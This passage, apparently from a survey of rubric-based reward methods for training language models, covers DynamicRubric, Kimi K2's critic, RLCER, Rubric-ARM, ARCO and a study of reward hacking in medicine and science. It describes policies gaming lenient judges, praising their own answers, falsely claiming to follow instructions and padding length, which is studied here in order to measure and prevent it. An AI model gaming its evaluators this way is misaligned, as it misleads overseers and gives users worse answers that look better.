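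A single ranking by GPT-4 is not very stable. Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, built a similar dataset from seven newer models and had GPT-4 rank each set of answers five times in shuffled order. Only 8.4% of the top answers came first all five times. That is far more than random ranking would produce, and much of the disagreement was probably over answers of nearly equal quality. Training on the half of the data with the most consistent rankings matched or beat training on all of it in five of six languages. Wang and colleagues removed broken, repetitive and evasive answers from Nectar, leaving 24,000 examples, but did not filter for consistent rankings.

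The DynamicRubric paper says the method can run without an external judge or reward model, given ranked data. In the paper's experiments, though, that data came from an external judge, GPT-4, so the rubric writer learned in part to agree with GPT-4.

The rankings may also lose their value as the policy improves. Suppose all its answers now give the correct dose and half warn against drinking alcohol with the medicine, but none of the seven ranked answers mentions alcohol. A criterion that rewards the warning and one that rewards leaving it out would each earn 0.25 for discrimination. Neither changes the order of the ranked answers, so the rankings don't help in choosing between the two criteria.

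However, comparisons between weak answers can still teach a strong model in which direction to change. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. The model already wrote 5.9 headings on average, more than in either example, and after training it wrote 81.1. When they reversed the preference, it wrote 1.1. In a more realistic test, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of answers written by models with 3 and 1.5 billion parameters did as well as one trained on preference data from much stronger models.

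So a policy that has surpassed the ranked answers can keep learning from them where the same qualities still matter. The headings also show the danger, because the preference contained no information about when to stop. If GPT-4 in 2023 tended to prefer the more detailed of two short answers, a rubric that agrees with it might keep rewarding detail after answers have become too long. The effect may be weaker in DynamicRubric, which uses its ranked answers only to test rubrics, whereas Geng and colleagues trained directly on the pairs.

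### How accurate the evaluator became

Wang and colleagues tested the trained writer on six collections of answers with known preferences. The first four contain pairs of answers, and the last two contain longer lists from which the evaluator must pick the best. A tie for first place counts as an error. Nemotron-70B is a reward model that gives each answer a single score without a rubric.

| Accuracy (%) | Qwen3-8B as writer, untrained | Qwen3-32B as writer, untrained | Qwen3-8B as writer, trained | Nemotron-70B |
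|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 36.4 | 46.4 | 57.4 | 66.0 |
| Personalized-RewardBench | 53.7 | 67.6 | 73.3 | 68.6 |
| RM-Bench | 52.2 | 64.7 | 69.8 | 85.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 54.7 | 64.6 | 68.7 | 72.8 |
| AEOLLM | 17.8 | 29.7 | 51.2 | 57.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 12.0 | 15.1 | 28.0 | 20.4 |

The trained 8B writer beat the untrained 32B one in every test, and kept that lead with each of five different judges, including one from the Llama family. This is better evidence of transfer than EvoLM provides, since EvoLM's rubrics gained little with a judge from another family. The LMSYS result needs some caution because its reference rankings also come from Nectar, so the writer was tested on new prompts but against the same preferences it was trained on.

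Some of the improvement comes from breaking ties. On JudgeBench, the untrained writer scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, which can easily happen when ties count as errors. A second measure, nDCG, gives partial credit for the order of a whole list. In the hurricane example, the tied pair gets 0.8155, the average of the two possible orders, so breaking ties at random would not change nDCG on average. On AEOLLM, training nearly tripled the accuracy but raised nDCG only from 0.894 to 0.898, and the untrained 32B writer had 0.902. There, the trained writer seems to produce far fewer ties but rank only slightly better, and breaking ties helps in training only if the better answer is placed first.

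### Policies trained with DynamicRubric

For the policy experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,000 prompts and compared several reward sources. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results. A 235-billion-parameter model wrote the fixed rubrics from the prompt alone, following the approach of Gunjal and colleagues.

| Policy | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard 2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
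| Original Qwen3-8B | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Trained with Nemotron-70B | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Trained with Skywork-27B, another reward model | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Trained with fixed rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| Trained with DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |
| Original Qwen3-32B | 50.2 | 20.8 | 29.7 | 62.0 |

DynamicRubric raised the 8B model to the level of the original 32B model or above. When GPT-4.1 judged the same policies, the lead over fixed rubrics grew to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.2 on Arena-Hard. Llama-3.1-8B also improved on all four tests, so the result doesn't depend on one judge or one base model. As with EvoLM, accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness. Nemotron-70B was more accurate than the trained writer on four of the six collections but hardly improved the policy.

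The comparison with fixed rubrics changes more than whether the writer sees the answers, because DynamicRubric's writer was also trained on GPT-4's rankings and the 235B writer was not. Training a policy with an untrained writer that sees the answers would have shown how much of the gain comes from seeing them. Wang and colleagues also don't report answer lengths, so longer answers may explain part of the gain, as they probably did for OnlineRubrics.

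Training the policy with DynamicRubric took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training without a reward model. Training with fixed rubrics took 2.5 times as many, not counting the work of writing them, and training with the reward models took between 2.2 and 3.5 times as many.

### Updated and stale evaluators

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the writer needs further training as the policy changes. After one full round, they trained two versions of the writer further, one on answers from the original policy and one on answers from the improved policy. The version trained on the improved policy's answers gained more, and further training on the original policy's answers lowered accuracy in some cases. Both versions started from the same writer, so the comparison is fairly clean.

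They then trained the improved policy for a second round, using either the first-round writer or the updated one. The updated writer led to larger gains on all four benchmarks, but it had also had more training, so the newer answers it trained on may not fully explain the difference. The writer trained for equally long on old answers would have been a better comparison, but they didn't use it to train a policy. Even the first-round writer saw the current answers before writing each rubric, so only its way of choosing criteria was out of date.

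### Without the ranked answers

In an ablation, the writer averaged 58.1% on the six collections with both parts of its reward, 52.7% without the discrimination reward, and 56.9% without the ranked answers.

The version without ranked answers did much better than the reversal argument might suggest. The writer began as a language model with a fair idea of what makes an answer good, and its instructions were to phrase every criterion so that "yes" means good. The discrimination reward favours neither the correct ranking nor its reverse, so the writer's initial tendency to rank better answers higher can last for a while. The accuracy measure also counts ties as errors, which favours rubrics that discriminate between answers.

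The ablation gives little evidence about longer training, where small errors about which answers are better could build up. It also tests only the rubric writer. Wang and colleagues did not train a policy with the version that lacked ranked answers, and a policy would find and exploit a criterion that favors worse answers. In EvoRubrics, the policy trained without expert rubrics did worse on three of four benchmarks.

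### WeChat Search

Tencent used DynamicRubric to train WeLM-V4-80B-A3B, the model that writes AI answers in WeChat Search, and compared it with the previous production model in an A/B test. Total search volume, time spent and the number of positive user actions all rose by statistically significant amounts. The new model now handles all the traffic, tens of millions of requests a day. Wang and colleagues say that newly ranked answers are still used to correct the evaluator in production, but they don't say who ranks the answers or how often.

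They withhold the size of every effect, citing business confidentiality. Another Tencent team, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), published figures for the same search engine in *WeSearch*, from a month-long test of a new, unrelated system for finding documents. The share of results that users clicked rose by 0.68%, time on the results page by 0.71%, and article clicks per user by 2.27%. On a service of this size, effects well under 1% can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that DynamicRubric made a difference users would notice.

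Search volume is also hard to interpret. It equals the number of visits times the number of searches per visit. More visits suggest that people find the service useful, but more searches per visit may mean that the first answer failed. Kohavi et al. (2012) report that when a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing gave users very poor results, distinct queries per user went up by more than 10%.

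Other search teams therefore count repeated searching as a bad sign. In *AGR* (2026), users rephrased their queries 0.69% less often, which the paper presents as a sign of greater satisfaction. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) reports a test at the Chinese search company Baidu and lists both a 1.45% fall in changed queries and a 1.85% rise in daily users as improvements. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, Bing's measure of success includes the number of sessions per user. Wang and colleagues' total combines visits and repeated searches, so it cannot distinguish more visits from more repeated searching.

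Time spent has a similar problem. People may stay longer because an answer is worth reading, or because it is long and they are still looking for what they need. A rubric that favoured length could therefore raise time spent without improving the answers. The count of positive actions can also rise just because there are more searches. If searches went up by 2% and positive actions by 1%, positive actions per search would have fallen.

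None of these measures would detect a false claim in a fluent answer, because a user who believes the claim has no reason to behave differently. Zhang and colleagues also ran a blind test in which annotators compared results from the old and new systems side by side, and the new system came out ahead by 2 to 3%. A similar test of WeChat's AI answers, with fact-checking, would reveal more about their quality than a rise in searches does.

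## Tying criteria to an outside signal: Kimi K2, RLCER, Rubric-ARM and ARCO

EvoRubrics compares its criteria with physicians' rubrics, and DynamicRubric tests its own on ranked answers. Four other systems check a changing evaluator against correct answers, preference labels or task outcomes. Each signal corrects only some of the evaluator's errors.

| System | What changes besides the policy | Outside signal | What the signal leaves open |
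|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | The judge | Results on checkable tasks | Tone, and when to express doubt |
| RLCER | The rubric writer | Correct final answers | Whether a criterion describes a cause of success |
| Rubric-ARM | The rubric writer and the judge, before policy training | Labels for the preferred answer | The habits of whoever gave the labels |
| ARCO | A model that writes and scores criteria | Whether the agent's final answer is right | How much each step contributed |

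### Kimi K2: a judge updated on checkable tasks

Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how K2 acts as its own critic on work that a program cannot score, such as creative writing. K2 compares its answers in pairs and ranks them under written rubrics. It learned to judge from preference data before reinforcement learning began.

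The core rubrics cover clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. To prevent gaming, two further rules bar answers from opening with a compliment such as "Good question!" and from explaining why they are good or how they fulfilled the request.

The rule against self-justification stops a policy from using an easy way to influence the judge, which is to praise its own answer. Without it, a policy could end a poem by remarking that the poem captures the grandmother's warmth, and the critic might count the remark as evidence of warmth. Moonshot expected similar behaviour in tasks with explicit instructions and added a separate check there for answers that falsely claim to have followed them.

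Moonshot keeps updating the critic during training, but the Kimi K2 report doesn't describe any rewriting of these rubrics. The critic can weigh most of the rules against its own assessment of quality, and it is trained on the policy's current answers to problems with checkable results. If it ranks an elegant proof with a wrong result above a clumsy one with the right result, the known result exposes the mistake. Moonshot hopes this training will also improve the critic's judgment on tasks that no program can check.

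That seems plausible for factual accuracy and reasoning, but less so for tone, since the solution to an equation contains no information about how to write a letter of condolence. The initial preference data covered tone, but the report mentions only checkable tasks as a source of later updates. The critic's judgment of tone could therefore drift uncorrected as its weights change.

The report also doesn't explain how Moonshot turned results into training examples for the critic, or compare the updated critic with a fixed one. K2 did well on open-ended tests, including a win rate of 85.0% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard 2.0. But many other parts of its training could have contributed, so these scores are weak evidence about whether updating the critic helped.

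Moonshot admits one side effect, which is that the rubrics may favour answers that "appear confident and assertive" even when the question is ambiguous. It gives two reasons. The rules penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics reward a single clear answer when a user asks for a recommendation. (The two rules as printed don't mention hedging, so the critic apparently applies the ban on self-assessment broadly.)

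Updating the critic on checkable tasks is unlikely to correct this, because a program that compares final answers gives a lucky guess the same credit as a justified result and scores "probably 12" no higher than "12".

Moonshot's next report, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), extends model-based judging to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents or other artifacts. The judging supplements verified results where these exist. To limit gaming, Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics suited to different tasks. This should help against tricks that work on only one rubric, but not against a bias that all the rubrics share. The report's description of rewards doesn't cover whether checkable tasks still update the judge. Its examples of judged qualities include level of detail and visual appeal, but not well-calibrated confidence.

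### RLCER: criteria that predict correct answers

RLCER uses correct answers to select criteria instead of training a judge. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (Sheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. An ordinary outcome reward gives all correct solutions the same score, however roundabout the reasoning.

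For each mathematics problem, the policy writes several solutions. In a second role, it reads a solution and proposes criteria for the reasoning, each with a number of points. A frozen verifier checks every solution against every criterion. A criterion counts only if some solutions meet it and others do not, and meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with a correct final answer. EvoRubric uses the same threshold, but for agreement between rubrics that the policy itself wrote.

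A solution earns

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise −1) + reasoning score between 0 and 1

Correct solutions therefore earn between 1 and 2, and wrong ones between −1 and 0. A bad criterion can change the order among correct solutions or among wrong ones, but it can never lift a wrong solution above a correct one.

Under the published definition, no criterion can pass the filter when a group's solutions are all correct or all wrong, because correctness doesn't vary and the correlation is undefined. RLCER therefore adds no signal in these groups, where the outcome reward gives none either.

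The rubric writer's reward is the share of its criteria that pass the filter, plus a point for valid formatting. Some criteria will pass by luck. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct, and four meet a criterion unrelated to correctness. The correlation exceeds 0.2 if at least three of those four are correct, which occurs in 17 of the 70 possible arrangements, or 24%.

RLCER allows criteria with negative points, but the filter formula printed in the paper requires even these to correlate positively with correct solutions. A sensible penalty, such as −3 for contradicting an earlier step, would apply mostly to wrong solutions and so fail the test. A penalty would pass only if correct solutions incurred it more often than wrong ones. The software may handle negative points differently from the formula.

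### When a good predictor stops predicting

A criterion can predict correct answers without helping to produce them. Suppose the criterion is "checks the result by a second method". At first, the policy adds a second method mainly on problems it can solve, so solutions with a check are usually right. Once the check earns points, the policy also learns to add one on problems it cannot solve. The next table shows what could happen in two groups of eight solutions.

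| | With a check | Of these, correct | Without a check | Of these, correct | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the criterion earns points | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After training on it | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Both groups have four correct solutions. Training made the check more common but did not improve the mathematics, and the check no longer indicates whether the answer is correct.

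RLCER recalculates the correlation from the policy's current solutions, so it would now reject the criterion. A list of criteria chosen before training would keep using it to reward the policy. But RLCER rejects the criterion only after the policy has picked up the habit, and doing so doesn't reward the policy for dropping it.

The verifier can also create a false correlation. If it detects that a solution is right, it may grade everything else in the solution more generously, so that almost any criterion appears to predict success. *When the Critic Falls Behind* tries to prevent this in its own setting with a judge prompt that forbids guessing whether an agent's run succeeded and asks for a word-for-word quotation of the offending action for any violated criterion.

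### What RLCER gained

Sheng and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, after teaching them both roles with examples from a stronger model. Across seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the 8B model averaged 48.3% with RLCER and 46.9% with outcome rewards alone, while the 4B model averaged 42.9% and 42.1%. The 8B model's largest gain was 2.7 points on a 2024 mathematics competition, equivalent to less than one of the competition's 30 problems. The gains are fairly consistent but small, so repeated training runs would be needed to confirm them.

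In another experiment, the reasoning score was the only reward, and accuracy on two mathematics tests still rose. Random scores produced no improvement. Sheng and colleagues describe using only the reasoning score as training without outcome rewards. The policy's reward did leave out outcomes, but which criteria counted still depended on the known answers.

They also removed the part of the writer's reward that depends on valid criteria. The policy then met the criteria more and more easily, while the criteria's average correlation with correctness stayed flat. When they kept that part, the correlation rose during training, the reasoning score fell, and the policy ended with higher accuracy in mathematics. This suggests that the reward counters saturation. The rising correlation could also mean that the writer had begun to put expected results into its criteria, as EvoLM's writer did, in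 which case the reasoning score would partly repeat the outcome reward.

The best evidence that the criteria do more than correlate with success is that the model's accuracy improved when its prompt included the rubrics. Following a criterion that merely correlates with success shouldn't help. But if the rubric writer had read a first attempt before producing the rubrics, as it does in training, some of the gain may come from having a second try.

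### Rubric-ARM: taking turns to match preferences

RLCER needs problems with known answers, but preference labels also exist for open-ended work such as essays and advice. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to train a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B.

The writer produces a rubric from the request alone. The judge reads the rubric and two answers, then chooses one of the answers. Whichever model is being trained gets a point if the choice matches the label. The judge also earns credit for addressing every criterion before it decides.

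One test request opens with a description of war and then asks whether a thumb war is violent. An answer about armed conflict misled two other judge models. Rubric-ARM's rubric included a hard rule that the answer must address thumb wars directly, and its judge chose the answer that did.

The rubric writer and the judge train in turns, with one frozen while the other updates, so that each has a stable target. Suppose a rubric for job applications includes "relevant experience" and gets a reward when the judge picks the letter labelled as preferred. If the judge's weights change in the same update and it then applies "relevant" more strictly, the same rubric may get no reward the next time. The writer's reward would then reflect changes in the judge as well as changes in the rubric.

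Xu and colleagues support their schedule with a calculation of how noisy each model's updates are. Let p be the chance that the judge chooses the labelled answer under a given rubric, and let u measure how strongly the probability of a sampled output responds to the model's weights. Then

variance for the judge = p(1 − p) × |u|²

variance for the writer = average of p(1 − p) × |u|² + variance of p × u between rubrics

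Each line uses the u of the model being trained. At p = 0.8, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.16. The writer's updates have extra noise because it tries different rubrics, and some make the judge's task easier than others. This makes them noisier than the judge's updates unless the writer's u is too small compared with the judge's. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge should train first, so that the writer at least learns from a competent judge.

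This supports the order in which the models train more than it supports alternating between them. Both lines describe one model training while the other stays fixed, so the calculation doesn't cover simultaneous updates. The ablation has the same gap, since none of its runs updates both models together. Across ten tests of choosing the better answer, accuracy averaged 74.8% when the judge trained first and 72.4% when the writer did. About 70% of that difference comes from a single test on precise instructions, where the scores were 41.9% and 24.4% respectively. The claim that alternating avoids instability is therefore plausible but unmeasured.

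The policy has no part in this loop, because the labelled pairs come from existing datasets and Xu and colleagues freeze the writer and the judge before using them to train a policy. The criteria therefore cannot shift to favour the policy's habits, but they also cannot be updated to penalise a trick that the policy finds later. The policy's average score kept rising over three rounds of preference training, which is reassuring, though three rounds is a short test.

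### The habits inside preference labels

Unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, a preference label can reflect tone, but it also reflects everything else that influenced the annotator's choice. If annotators tended to pick the longer answer, a rubric that asks for thorough coverage will often lead the judge to the labelled answer, and so receive a high reward in Rubric-ARM.

Length seems to affect the results. Xu and colleagues used the finished evaluator to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose 22.7 points, from 33.5% to 56.2%. After adjustment for length, it rose 8.6 points, from 36.2% to 44.8%. A policy trained with RM-R1, a judge model from earlier work, shows much the same pattern, with gains of 19.7 points before adjustment and 6.5 after. Learning the rubrics from labels didn't remove the problem, though it isn't specific to rubrics.

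The label also doesn't record why an answer is better. A capable judge could recognise the preferred answer without the rubric, then write comments on each criterion to match its choice. All rubrics would then earn about the same reward, whatever they contained. Giving credit for addressing every criterion makes the rubric harder to skip, and removing that credit lowered the average from 74.8% to 72.6%. But a judge can still discuss a criterion without basing its choice on it.

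### ARCO: step scores that add up to the outcome

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the video-script study) applies criteria to single steps. It trains agents to answer questions that take several searches, such as when the university where Sergei Tokarev taught was founded. At each step, the agent either searches or submits its answer.

A second model of the same size reads the question, the earlier steps and the latest action. It writes three criteria for that action and gives three scores between −1 and 1, whose average is the step's score. This rubric model and the policy both learn from the same runs. The rubric model minimises

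loss = (sum of step scores − outcome)² + penalty for changes in wording

The outcome is 1 if the submitted answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. Nobody labels individual steps, so many ways of scoring them fit the outcome equally well. The next table shows three for a successful run.

| Scoring | First search | Second search | Answer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over the steps | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |
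| All on the answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second search blamed | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1 |

To train the policy, ARCO credits each action with its own score plus all later ones, then subtracts the average for steps at that position. Before the subtraction, the first search gets 1 under all three scorings, the same as it would get from the outcome alone. The second search gets 0.7, 1 or 0.1, depending on the scoring. If the answer receives the whole score, every action gets 1, and the step scores add nothing to a plain outcome reward.

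The trained scores lean in that direction. Tian and colleagues found that the score for submitting an answer was 0.33 to 0.44 higher in runs that ended in a right answer than in runs that ended in a wrong one, while the score for a search was only 0.03 to 0.08 higher. A randomly chosen final answer from a successful run would outscore one from a failed run 82–87% of the time. For searches, the figure was only 58–65%, where 50% is chance. Separate feedback would be most useful for early searches, since the outcome is least informative about them. Tian and colleagues suggest a constraint that takes a step's position into account.

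The outcome can also mislead. An agent that guesses 1755 without searching gets a total of 1 if the guess is right, while one that finds the correct university but misreads the date gets 0. Guessing should earn a lower average score over many runs because it usually fails, but a set of only 2,000 questions may produce enough lucky guesses to affect training.

### Keeping the wording readable

ARCO penalizes changes in wording because the rubric model can produce accurate sums without writing sensible criteria. In principle, it could write one meaningless string when it expects success and another when it expects failure, then derive the score for each step from the string. The loss would fall, but the text would be useless to a reader. The penalty measures how far the probabilities of the rubric's words have moved from those of a frozen copy of the model made before reinforcement learning,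 and ARCO adds that distance to the loss. The frozen copy learned its style from rubrics written by GPT-5.4, so ARCO still depends on GPT-5.4 for its language, although it needs no outside judge during reinforcement learning.

The size of the danger is unclear. The loss doesn't directly reward word choices that lead to convenient scores, because the gradient cannot pass through the sampled text. The wording can still change as a side effect, since writing and scoring share most of their weights. A run without the penalty would show whether the text degenerates, but the ablation removes only other parts. The table gives the percentage of 500 questions answered exactly.

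| Version | HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ARCO | 42.8 | 36.4 | 65.2 |
| Scores without any rubric text | 39.8 | 35.2 | 62.4 |
| Three fixed criteria for every step | 38.0 | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| Rubric model cannot see earlier steps | 41.6 | 35.4 | 64.6 |
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 28.0 | 60.8 |

Written criteria seem to help, although the differences from the full version range from 3 to 24 questions. ARCO leads the best competing method by 4 to 14 questions across three benchmarks and two base models. For both ARCO and its competitors, the developers chose the best checkpoint on the same questions used for the reported results, which makes small gaps harder to interpret.

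A criterion may be readable and still not explain the score beside it. The reinforcement learning loss depends only on the average of a step's three scores, so it doesn't tie each score to its own criterion. The rubric model learned that link earlier, from GPT-5.4's annotations, and the link could weaken during reinforcement learning. When the developers grouped criteria with similar meanings, they found that the model had given somewhat different scores to paraphrases of one requirement for the same action. They see this as a way of giving more weight to important themes, but we would also expect it if the scores were only loosely connected to the text.

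Asking for longer rubrics increased repetition. Rubrics with nine criteria covered only about three themes, and in a run with seven criteria, all seven for one step were identical word for word. Such cases were rare, but the penalty would do little to prevent them if the frozen copy already tended to repeat itself.

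## Passing the rubric while answers get worse: tests in medicine and science

A policy's rubric score can rise while its answers get worse, either because the judge gives undeserved credit or because the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured these two problems separately. Some of them had also developed OnlineRubrics, but here language models wrote the rubrics before training, and the rubrics stayed fixed. The results therefore show what a policy learns to exploit, but not whether rewriting the criteria during training would have prevented it.

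### Judge errors and rubric gaps

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a public collection. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as judge and another used the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three newer models from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) formed a panel that was not used in training.

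The panel checked the same answers against the same rubrics as the training judge to find the judge's errors. It also compared answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it, to find gaps in the rubrics. If the panel's preference changes when it no longer sees the rubric, the judge's mistakes cannot be the only problem.

The next table shows how often three candidate judges disagreed with the panel's majority on answers from the untrained model, as a percentage of all their verdicts.

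| Judge | Medicine, wrongly accepted | Medicine, wrongly rejected | Science, wrongly accepted | Science, wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

All three erred mostly by accepting what they should have rejected. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic judges, describes this as typical. Such errors make gaming easier. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B are a reason for caution about EvoLM and RACE, which use a much smaller Qwen3 model as their judge. However, that judge gives one overall score instead of checking each criterion.

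### The exploitation rate

Every 25 training steps, the policy answered the same 300 test questions. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous check. Mahmoud and colleagues then calculate

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the question is how to treat a small burn at home.

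| Criterion | Weight | Judge, previous check | Judge, now | Panel models that accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cool the burn under running water for 20 minutes | 5 | no | yes | 3 |
| Warn that ice can damage the skin | 4 | no | yes | 0 |
| Say when to see a doctor | 3 | no | yes | 1 |
| Cover the burn with a clean dressing | 4 | yes | yes | 3 |

The first three criteria are newly credited and have a total weight of 12. The one about ice is the only one that all three panel models reject, so the rate is 4/12, or 33%. The advice on seeing a doctor doesn't count as exploited because only two of the three models reject it. The real calculation adds up the weights over all 300 questions.

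With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine with GPT-4o-mini also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise just because the policy is learning more slowly, so a rise does not by itself show that the policy is getting better at exploiting the judge. Suppose that between two checks the policy gains 100 points it deserves and 64 that the judge awards by mistake. The rate is 64/164, or 39%. If the policy later gains only 35 deserved points between checks and the same 64 by mistake, the rate is 64/99, or 65%.

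The reward curves are better evidence of exploitation. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so undeserved credit was accumulating. HealthBench scores rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper puts the loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but its own table of scores gives 19%. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports experiments in which independent quality scores peak and then decline while the training score keeps improving.

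Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates lower bounds because the rates count only credit that the whole panel rejected. This assumes that unanimous rejections are correct. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared each model's verdicts with those of human experts, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement. In medicine, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, the panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. By this measure, GPT-OSS-120B judged as well as the panel models, so some of the credit the panel rejected may have been deserved. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini gave undeserved credit is stronger, since it agreed less with the experts in both fields.

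### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts a partly met criterion | 36.0% | Names three signs that a burn needs medical care | Names two |
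| Treats something implied as stated | 34.6% | States that ice can damage burned skin | Recommends cool water and never mentions ice |
| Accepts something merely similar | 29.4% | Says to cool the burn for 20 minutes | Says to cool it "for a few minutes" |

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of checking text against a rubric, not weaknesses specific to one model.

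The exact shares are less informative, because the categories overlap. An answer that gives a recommendation without the required reason falls into the second category, but it also meets only part of a criterion. GPT-5.4 was also on the panel, and it was instructed to explain how the judge had been fooled, so it had no opportunity to conclude that the judge was right.

*MetaRubric* tested for undeserved credit more directly by deleting the passage that was supposed to have earned it, and the judge sometimes still gave the credit. Such an error can reverse the direction of training. Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The mean is 0.6, so the first answer has a positive advantage. If 0.2 of its score was undeserved, its score should be 0.5 and the mean 0.55, which would make its advantage negative.

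### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three large models to check every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a cheaper warning sign, the self-internalisation gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. The policy writes ten answers to each test question with the rubric in its prompt. It then calculates how probable each answer is with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

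gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric)

Both values are averages per token (a word or part of a word). If an answer has a log-probability of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. If training raises the value without the rubric to −0.7, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with the rubric even when it can't see the rubric.

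Those answers are hard to match. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model 0.75 when its prompt included the rubric, while the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. Some of the difference probably comes from copying, since about half the weight in the medical rubrics is for stating particular facts, which the rubric supplies.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two measures that improve for most of a run will correlate strongly, so a better test is whether they are at their best at about the same time. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. GPT-4o-mini's scores peaked at or near the end of training, so they gave no reason to stop earlier.

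However, stopping at the right moment made only a small difference. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the gap's best value lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, while stopping at the training judge's highest score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The peak was also quite flat. For the smallest policy, the panel's score was 0.379 at both step 250 and step 350.

The gap shows whether the policy is still learning to meet the rubric's criteria, but not whether those criteria are the right ones. With GPT-OSS-120B as judge, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when it judged without the rubric. If developers rewrote the rubrics during training, they would also have to measure the gap on a fixed set of rubrics.

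### Better by the rubric, worse overall

For the main comparison, the panel compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the final model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. Both methods produced a clear winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it.

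The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Saturation cannot explain this decline. The trained model still earned only about 43% of the available points, up from 29% before training, so the rubrics had plenty of room to distinguish between answers.

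A more accurate judge limited the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. (These figures seem to come from one panel member, which would explain why 0.95 differs from the 1.02 in the table.)

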